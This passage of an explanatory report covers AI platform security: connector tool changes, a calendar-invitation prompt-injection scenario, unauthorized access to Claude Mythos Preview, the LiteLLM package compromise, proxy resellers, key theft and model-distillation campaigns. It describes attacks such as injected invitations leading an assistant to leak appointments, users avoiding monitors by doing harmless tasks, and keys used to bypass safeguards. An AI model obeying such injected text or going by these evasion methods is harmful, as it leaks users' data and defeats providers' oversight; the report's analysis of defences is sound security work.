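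PromptArmor sells monitoring of such changes, so it benefits if they look alarming. Its "every nine minutes" figure includes every change, and most are probably ordinary product updates. The 21 connectors that gained write tools are under 1% of the total. But the 37% may understate the six-week rate of change. The two directories held about 1,440 connectors in early May, according to PromptArmor, so many of the 2,517 must have been added during the study and had less time to change.

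Kraishan independently measured a different population, the official MCP registry. In August 2026 it held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had more than one published version. Of those 8,900, 51.1% (about 21% of the whole registry) had changed their description, software packages or web address between versions, and 40.6% had changed something while keeping the same identifiers. The changed servers include 370, or 4.2% of those with more than one version, that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software could distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

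Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and measured a slower rate. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and three-quarters of those observed for long enough never changed. The most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so neither Kraishan nor Bharti could see changes to the tools themselves, and their figures may miss what PromptArmor counted. The registry is also full of small projects (Kraishan's median server had one GitHub star), whereas PromptArmor's list includes many large commercial products that constantly add features.

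PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to predict future ones, but Bharti found that rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. It also could not have covered new arrivals. Bharti recommends regularly sweeping the whole catalogue and rechecking an entry whenever its text changes, which software can detect by comparing hashes (short fingerprints of the text).

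OpenAI has moved towards this approach. It used to freeze the tool list at review. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez asked why an edited description had not appeared in ChatGPT and was told that any such change needed a new version and a new review. OpenAI now scans published servers regularly, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, or daily, according to its submission guide. A new tool becomes available once it passes automated checks, and an old definition stays in use until its replacement passes. Developers no longer wait for a full review, but a new write tool can now reach users without anyone at OpenAI looking at it.

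Both systems are vulnerable to changes on the developer's live server, which take effect before a scan can find them. OpenAI stores the tool definition but still sends calls to that server. The malicious update to postmark-mcp copied outgoing email without adding a tool, so a check of tool definitions alone could have missed it.

### A calendar connector gains a new tool

Suppose the espresso firm's manager approves a calendar connector for the staff's AI assistant. The connector has two tools, one that lists events and one that finds free times. A month later the developer adds a third, which creates an event and emails an invitation to each guest. Many customers probably asked for it.

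Calendars contain text from strangers, because anyone can send an invitation. A prompt injection in an invitation could now lead the assistant to create an event, copy confidential appointments into its description and invite the attacker. The new tool would probably pass the provider's checks, since sending invitations is a legitimate function.

Whether the firm's other controls catch the change depends partly on how the developer makes it. The developer might label the new tool honestly, mislabel it as read-only, or leave the tool definitions unchanged and alter what an existing tool does on the server.

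| Control | New tool, honest label | New tool, labelled read-only | Existing tool altered on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned tool list; new tools wait for the administrator | Held | Held | Missed |
| Only new read-only tools enabled automatically | Held | Missed, unless the provider spots the label | Missed |
| Least privilege: read-only access to the calendar | Calendar service refuses | Calendar service refuses | Calendar service refuses |
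| Renewed consent when scopes grow | User asked, if the first grant was read-only | Same | Same |
| Allowlist of guests' domains | Outside guests refused, once a rule covers the tool | Same | Probably missed |

Pinning means keeping the approved version until somebody approves another. ChatGPT administrators can do this for tools by choosing to disable new actions. If an administrator initially selects both read and write actions, ChatGPT also selects a setting that enables every future action, even if the connector has only read tools at the time. A firm can pin the package itself for software it runs on its own computers. A user who had stayed on version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would have avoided the malicious line of code. A remote server offers no package to pin, so Kraishan suggests that client software at least remember the server's host and warn the user if the host changes.

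A connected tool's behavior can change while its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) detects such changes by sending a tool test calls and comparing its answers with earlier ones. Over 77 days, seven tools gave different answers although their servers' version numbers had not changed. One of them reported current conditions, which should vary, so this kind of check also needs a way to ignore harmless changes. In a trial on 16 benchmark tasks in which a tool was swapped, checking identity before use cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

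Least privilege means giving an application only the permissions that its job requires. It is the strongest control in this example because the calendar service enforces it. If the connector has a read-only scope, the service refuses to create the event, regardless of the tool's label or what the model has read. But a read-only scope does not stop the connector's server from copying the events it can already read. Deciding how much access is too much also takes judgement. *Lost in Permissions* (2026) flags Microsoft 365 applications whose permissions are unusual for their subject. One flagged application could read an organisation's entire directory, which is worth questioning, but another asked only for five basic sign-in permissions.

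If staff follow least privilege when they connect an application, they must consent again when a new tool needs wider access. With read-only access, the new tool will fail until they approve a wider scope on a new OAuth screen, where a careful reader would notice the word "create". If they granted full access at the start, the tool works at once without a new request. PromptArmor counted 1,686 new tools but only 86 new scopes. One scope can cover several tools, but the gap suggests that many tools arrived without a new request for consent.

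The manager could allowlist recipients by using a parameter constraint to limit guests to the firm's own email domain, though this would keep out the firm's suppliers as well as the attacker. An allowlist of network addresses would not help, because the invitation leaves through the calendar service, which has to be on the list. The manager can only write the recipient rule once the tool exists, so it works best with a pinned tool list that blocks the tool until the rule is in place.

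### Slower tools and large vendors

Strict review delays useful tools, and large vendors can more easily spare staff for the paperwork. A developer who wants to reach both ChatGPT and Claude users goes through two reviews, because Claude approvals don't transfer to OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't estimate how long a review will take or accept requests to speed one up. When its *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* announced less repeat review work, one developer replied by asking about timelines. Only trusted developers with an established relationship with OpenAI can use a separate server address for each customer, a common arrangement in business software. Anthropic picks connectors for Verified review if they look highly useful to Claude's users, which probably favours products that already have many users.

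The directories have grown despite review. Wang and colleagues counted 122 apps in ChatGPT's directory in December 2025 and 888 on 4 May 2026. PromptArmor, whose count differs slightly, found that the number rose from 1,014 in early May to 1,933 at the end of June. Anthropic says in an older FAQ about its directory that listing is free and that no developer is fast-tracked. Developers who cannot wait can offer their server as a custom connector, but their customers must then vet it themselves.

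A better answer to the objection is to be strict about permissions rather than about vendors. Popularity is only a weak sign of safety. In Kraishan's data, the most popular tenth of servers had fewer serious findings than average (7.5% against 11.1%), but stars and findings were almost uncorrelated across the whole registry. Large vendors also make many of the changes that need a second look, and Datadog, Zscaler and Monday.com head PromptArmor's list. A provider could quickly admit any developer's read-only tools after automated checks, and hold new write tools and wider scopes until a person approves them.

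The extra work looks manageable for a provider. The 1,686 new tools that PromptArmor counted on existing connectors come to about 40 a day across both directories, and only some of them can write data. ChatGPT's total number of actions grew by about 13,000 over roughly the same period, mostly through new connectors that needed review anyway. Small firms would find daily approvals harder, since they may have no administrator. It is simpler for them to grant read-only access wherever the service offers it and to remove connectors that nobody uses.

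## Access through vendors, resellers and stolen keys

Reviewers can examine a connected application before anyone uses it, but the provider sees a calling application only as an API key and a stream of requests. The person using the key may not be the one who opened the account. Many companies get access through a cloud platform such as Microsoft's Azure, or through an aggregator, which sells many providers' models through one account. Contractors log in to systems that the provider has opened to their employer. Others buy access from resellers that the provider never approved, or use stolen keys.

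One account can therefore conceal many users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft, in about an hour, a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Banning such an account cuts off all its customers without identifying any of them.

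Intermediaries can have good reasons to withhold users' identities from a model's provider. A hospital, for example, may not want the provider to know which department is asking. But this privacy also helps people the provider has excluded. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies have sent requests through aggregators that automatically obscure user metadata.

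### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations would use it to secure their software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, puts the number at 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

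Bloomberg relied on documents it viewed and on one anonymous person. According to that person's account, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group belongs to a Discord channel that looks for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The forum user Tymoteusz quotes a further passage saying that this member had permission to use Anthropic's models because of contract work evaluating them. The group then guessed where Mythos was online from the format Anthropic had used for other models.

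Guessing the address was probably not enough on its own, since systems normally also require credentials. Anthropic's system, or the contractor's, presumably accepted the member's existing login for a model that the login was not meant to cover.

Anthropic confirmed to Bloomberg only that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor environment, meaning a system that an outside supplier uses. The Next Web reports that the company had no evidence of access beyond that environment or of any effect on its core systems. But Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

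The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group did this to avoid notice, and a monitor that looks for hacking would be unlikely to flag a web page.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the selected companies, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but his only evidence was that a Discord group had done so.

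### The reported link to Mercor and LiteLLM

Bloomberg's source said that a data breach at Mercor had revealed the format of the model's location. Mercor is a start-up that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source package that gives developers a single interface to many providers' models.

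On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public Python package library. LiteLLM is an attractive target because its users often keep keys for several providers in one place. Its makers believe the attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner in their build process, according to their summary in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, warned that the code stole secrets, survived restarts, and ran whenever any Python program started, even one that did not use LiteLLM. NHS Digital says the versions were uploaded at 10:39 UTC and quarantined at 13:38, while *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. Either would be long enough to reach companies whose servers install new versions automatically.

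The only firm link in the chain from LiteLLM to Mythos is Mercor's admission that the LiteLLM attack affected it. Reports link that attack to a group called TeamPCP, but The Record reported that another group, Lapsus$, claimed to hold hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that nobody has explained how Lapsus$ got the data. Only Bloomberg's source connects the stolen data to the guess about Mythos. Tom's Hardware blames the LiteLLM breach on fake security credentials from another company, Delve. LiteLLM's own explanation, a compromised scanner in the build process, is more convincing because such a scanner gives an attacker a way to insert code.

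Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). A provider can drop a careless supplier, but it cannot inspect every package that its suppliers install. It has more control over what an outsider can do with leaked information, for example by limiting contractors' accounts to the models they are evaluating and closing those accounts when the contract ends. An outsider then gains little by learning how the provider names its models.

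### Transfer stations

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and OpenAI blocks direct use of its API from several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Chinese customers get around these restrictions by using proxy services called transfer stations, which resell access and disguise where requests come from.

A customer pays the station, which issues its own key. The customer's software sends requests to the station's address instead of the provider's. The station forwards each request through one of its own accounts with the provider, usually from a country where the provider does business. The provider sees that account's name, payment card and location. The answer comes back the same way, and the station can keep a copy. If the provider bans the account, the station's software tries another.

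Stations open these accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use keys stolen from real companies. An earlier post by Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed AI developers' distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Such networks also spread requests over cloud platforms, so no single company sees them all. Identity checks make the accounts harder to open, but Lawfare reports that agents travel to low-income countries to recruit real people to complete verification in person.

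Most of the demand is benign. Lawfare lists professors, students, developers and hobbyists among the customers, some of whom pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. A station can afford these discounts by using stolen cards and keys, sharing subscriptions or selling its customers' conversations. The US agencies describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing each among many developers. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on exchanges with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. It also reports that MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, ran a proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. That service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

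### What resellers actually serve

A station can also save money by answering with a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied shadow APIs, their term for unofficial services that sell access to well-known models in restricted regions without documenting where that access comes from. They searched the published code of research papers for calls to such services and found 17 services in 187 papers, of which peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

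The researchers picked three popular services and tested eight models on each, 24 combinations in all. They used a fingerprinting program, LLMmap, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%) the closest match was not the advertised model. In three more the model matched, but the answers differed from the official ones by more than expected. Five of the eight models show the range:

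| Advertised model | Closest match, service A | Closest match, service E | Closest match, service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

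GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B are small open models that anyone can run cheaply, so a customer who paid for GPT-5 and got GLM-4-9B was badly cheated. Six of the 11 mismatches are like this, with a weaker or cheaper model than the one advertised. In the other five, the two models are closely related, and the supplied model is sometimes better than the one ordered. A reseller gains nothing by supplying GPT-4o to someone who paid for GPT-4o-mini, so some of these may be mistakes by the fingerprinting program. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, but that trial covered only three advertised models.

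A matching fingerprint did not guarantee the same performance either. On questions from US medical licensing exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though the fingerprint correctly identified the model in every case. The resellers may share a supplier or may have cut the model's reasoning short, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Their results cover three services at one point in time, and they did not test what resellers do with the questions they receive.

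### Claude's answers under Kimi's name

A developer can also advertise its own model but answer customers' requests with another company's. In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, of forwarding customers' requests to Claude without telling them and showing them Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus models, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic also says Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

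Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day. Each account would have looked like a light user, so a per-account limit would not have caught it.

Kimi's customers lost control of their data without any break-in. One user, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer building a system for a state-owned company disclosed internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese firms. All of this went to Anthropic, an American company, which read it and described it publicly. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers where their data was going.

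Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of picking out customers who used DeepSeek's models through coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and sending some of their requests to Claude.

These accusations come from Anthropic, a competitor of Moonshot. Moonshot declined to comment, NDTV Profit reported in *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusing Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, but that statement does not address whether Moonshot relayed its customers' requests.

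### Where keys leak and who pays

A developer who builds an API key into a phone app gives every user a copy. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps, unpack them and search the code for secrets. The same person harvested access tokens for GitHub, where many companies store their code. Other intruders took companies' AI keys from the companies' software suppliers. Keys can also leak through malicious packages, like the LiteLLM versions, and through conversations, as when Kimi's users disclosed credentials.

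Thieves can use a leaked credential almost at once. The criminal's system sent each working credential to a Telegram group in real time. In another case Anthropic describes, an intruder went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Owners can take much longer to react. One group used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and probed other targets.

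The owner of a stolen key has to pay for the thief's usage and then ask for a refund. The owner can also be blamed for the thief's attacks, because they appear in the provider's records under the owner's name.

In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that a group had collected exposed keys belonging to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, used them with custom software to get round the service's safeguards, and resold the access to people who made harmful images. The following month it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Owners who know a key has been stolen can cancel it in a few minutes, without having to pursue anyone across several countries.

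### Handling keys

API keys should be kept on a server, not in anything a customer can download. The server still has to check the requests it forwards to the model, or strangers can use the model without seeing the key.

Each application should also have its own key. If the firm's chatbot and its bookkeeping tool use different keys, the usage records show which key a thief is using, and the firm can cancel it without stopping the other application. This helps less if both keys are on one machine, where malware like LiteLLM's could find both.

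Ordinary keys work until someone cancels them. With short-lived credentials, an application proves its identity to a login service and receives a token that expires after, say, an hour. The thief who used a stolen key for three weeks would have had to steal a new token every hour. But malware that stays on the server can keep requesting new tokens, and the March LiteLLM malware was built to survive restarts. An hour may also be enough for an intruder to set up longer-lasting access.

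A spending cap limits the bill. If the espresso firm normally spends €40 a month and sets the cap at €100, a thief can cost it at most €60 more than usual. But the thief can shut down the chatbot until the next month by using up the allowance, and a thief who spends only a few euros may go unnoticed. A cap also doesn't protect the people the thief uses the model to attack.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package with its components pinned to fixed versions, escaped the March attack. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger checks, according to its *Security Update*. *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 October an attacker compromised the new process and published another malicious version, this time in the Docker registry as well. Customers who had pinned an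 earlier version avoided the malware, although pinning also delays security fixes.

### Duties on resellers and cloud partners

A provider can require approved resellers to verify their customers, attach a stable pseudonym for each customer to every request, and act on reports of abuse. The provider could then block one customer without learning anyone's name or cutting off the rest. These rules constrain only resellers that would lose something by breaking them. Zhang and colleagues found a valid company registration for only one of the 17 services they studied, and providers' terms already forbid reselling keys.

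Cloud platforms are easier to hold to a contract. Where a provider's model also runs on a partner's cloud, the partner usually knows the customer better than the provider does. Both companies therefore need the same identity checks, limits and monitoring, or people will move to the weaker route. NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation campaigns that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Attackers also compare models' safeguards. Anthropic reports that employees of Zhipu, a Chinese developer, gave up on Anthropic's Fable model and moved to its older Opus 4.6 and to a rival American model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

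The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare the activity they see, because a campaign spread across all three may look small to each. This comparison requires records, and some customers have agreements under which the provider does not store their requests. A bank may have good reasons to need such an agreement, but Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked researchers evade its controls.

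## Copying a model's abilities by training on its answers

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. Most distillation is a routine business practice. Providers use it to turn their own large models into cheaper ones, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as a common step in training this year's strongest models. Distillation becomes model extraction when the teacher's owner forbids it, and the big American providers' terms forbid using their models' answers to build a competing model.

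### From prompts to a trained student

The developer starts by choosing prompts, which can be the hardest step. According to Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, a typical fine-tuning dataset has around a million prompts. If the developer wants the student model to work as a coding agent, each prompt also needs an environment, such as a copy of a program and tests that show whether a change works.

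The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes a small-scale example in which researchers collected 4,000 training answers. They capped the answers' length and used a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely token nearly every time. The student received only the pairs of prompts and answers.

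Developers then filter the answers, removing any that are wrong, cut off or repetitive, and usually refusals as well. Software can check a sum or run a program's tests, but other answers need a judge, often another strong model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) used Claude to clean reasoning it had taken from Claude, in 770,609 exchanges over ten days.

In training, the developer adjusts the parameters of an existing model, the student, to make the teacher's answers more probable. The researchers in the small study froze the student's original parameters and trained only a small added set, which takes less computation. The developer tests the student before and after training on prompts it has not seen. Tests that resemble the training prompts can overstate the student's ability, so a careful developer also includes unfamiliar tasks.

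### Matching probabilities or copying text

Suppose a teacher has written "Your machine is leaking because of the" and, treating each word as one token, gives "gasket" a probability of 70%, "valve" 20% and "hose" 10%. The student gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher p and a student q, summed over every token v, it is

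KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

It equals zero when the two agree. Here it is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.20. Training reduces the average of this number over all positions in the text.

An outsider normally sees only the word the teacher's software picked, say "gasket", and can train the student to make that word more probable. For prompts x and the teacher's answers y, the developer minimises

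L = −Σ ln q(y | x)

summed over all the pairs. For the single word "gasket" the loss is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and *SODA* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to distil a model whose owner releases only text.

The same student minimizes both objectives. If the outsider asked the question many times at normal settings, "gasket" would come up 70% of the time, and the average loss would equal the KL divergence plus a term that does not depend on the student. But each answer reveals only one word rather than the probability of every word, so the outsider needs many more queries to learn as much. At a low temperature, "hose" would almost never appear, so the student would not learn that hoses sometimes leak.

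APIs normally rule out the first objective because they do not return the full list of probabilities. *EvoOPD* (2026) describes GPT and Gemini as generally exposing only text. Providers that return log-probabilities give them for only a few of the most likely tokens. Matching these one by one also requires a student that splits text into the same tokens as the teacher.

Training on text also gives the student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because it trains on the teacher's sentences and never on its own. Newer methods try to fix this through the API. In *EvoOPD*, the teacher reads the student's answers and writes diagnoses and corrections. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), the student trains against another model that tries to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's.

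### What the answers cost

The price of a dataset is the number of answers, times the tokens per answer, times the price per token. A million answers of 20,000 tokens each contain 20 billion tokens. The fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, is the same size, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost $300,000. A reseller's discount of 70% to 90% would cut that to between $30,000 and $90,000, and a company using stolen keys might pay almost nothing.

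Interconnects also estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude by February 2026, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At $15 per million, those tokens would cost $2.25 million to $6 million. The actual cost was probably lower even without discounts, because much of an agent's exchange is code and earlier messages resent to the model as input, and providers charge less for input than for output.

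These sums are far smaller than the cost of developing the teacher models. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cite an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. The answers are also only part of the cost of the student model, because its developer still has to train a base model, filter the data and do all the work that follows fine-tuning.

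### How much a student gains

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that small models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its style much better than its facts. They trained the models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data barely covered.

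Two 2025 experiments trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on another model's answers, with very different results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest with 30 questions. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini. Its score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also made it think for longer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reported that a version trained on R1's answers scored 73%, compared with 47% for a version that learned by trial and error.

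The training data now included worked reasoning as well as finished answers. The students had also changed, since Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics. A thousand examples probably taught it to reason at greater length with that knowledge more than they taught it anything new. Contest problems suit this kind of training because software can check the answers, so the gains may not carry over to other work. Both students also learned from full reasoning traces, which providers now mostly hide. According to Interconnects, Google probably stopped showing Gemini's traces because it feared distillation.

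Evidence on this year's strongest models is harder to weigh. Anthropic reports that in its own research distillation gave "significant uplift" in agent work, coding and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns had collected, but it gives no figures. In Lambert's experience, leading open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. He also writes in his newsletter that a new teacher's answers have sometimes made a student worse, so a company that can query the best model still has research to do before it benefits.

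### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed nearly four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 1% to DeepSeek. Anthropic has since reported larger campaigns.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | reported February 2026 | over 13 million |
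| Moonshot | reported February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | reported February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | over 12.1 million |

MiniMax targeted Claude's skill at coding and using tools. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot targeted the same skills, along with data analysis, computer vision and operating a computer through its screen. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a checklist, which produces scores that can be used for training by trial and error. It also had Claude write bland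 replies to politically sensitive questions and write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

Anthropic first described Alibaba's campaign in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. It counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Kundu in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 151 million exchanges for May to July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At Interconnects' figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, those 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least 75 times as many as in Olmo 3's dataset.

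The companies did more than collect answers. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to build practice environments for its own models. It also says that Xiaomi replayed its customers' coding sessions through Claude and had it play both the developer and the assistant. Zhipu turned public lists of software flaws into hacking exercises, sent them to another American company's best model to solve, and had Claude grade the results.

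Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same users. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and matched metadata from Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check any of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on selling them chips. Still, Anthropic cites several kinds of evidence, and some of its claims are specific enough for the companies to rebut.

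### The American government's advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work on AI.

Some of the details conflict. The agencies date DeepSeek's campaign to between late 2024 and mid-2025 and link it to two models, V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. But most of the 12 American models that the advisory lists as sources are newer than R1. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, well after the campaign supposedly ended. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4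 Mini" existed when R1 came out.

There may be an innocent explanation, since DeepSeek reused the names for a revised R1 in May 2025 and for V3.1 and V3.2 later that year, and the agencies may have meant all of these models. In that case Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have helped to train V3.2, though it cannot have helped to train the R1 that made DeepSeek famous. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek at the time of taking the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, but the list does not include o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of that period.

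The agencies also allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Between those dates, US export restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw Fable for nearly three weeks, so Moonshot had at most about two and a half weeks of access before K3's release. Moonshot could have added some Fable data late in training, but Lambert thinks training on Fable's answers probably had no effect on K3.

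The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the answers, the amount is small. At $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $15,000, and DeepSeek would have had to buy more than 370 billion to double its published cost. If they mean the cost of developing the models that gave the answers, the point is fair, but the same correction applies to any company that learns from a rival's model.

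Most of the denials have come from Chinese officials. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP. Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

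When US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build K3, China's Commerce Ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had done this and argued that distillation is common in both countries. This account comes from the summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, its translation of the statement. After the advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures against any sanctions, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

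The second part of that position has some support. Elon Musk acknowledged in court this year that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and allows such use, so the case differs from collecting Claude's answers through false accounts.

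### How much of China's progress it explains

The American agencies say that distillation lets the companies develop models much faster and more cheaply. Anthropic argues that Chinese advances "depend in significant part" on what the companies have taken from American models, and that observers are therefore wrong to conclude from these advances that restrictions on chip exports have failed.

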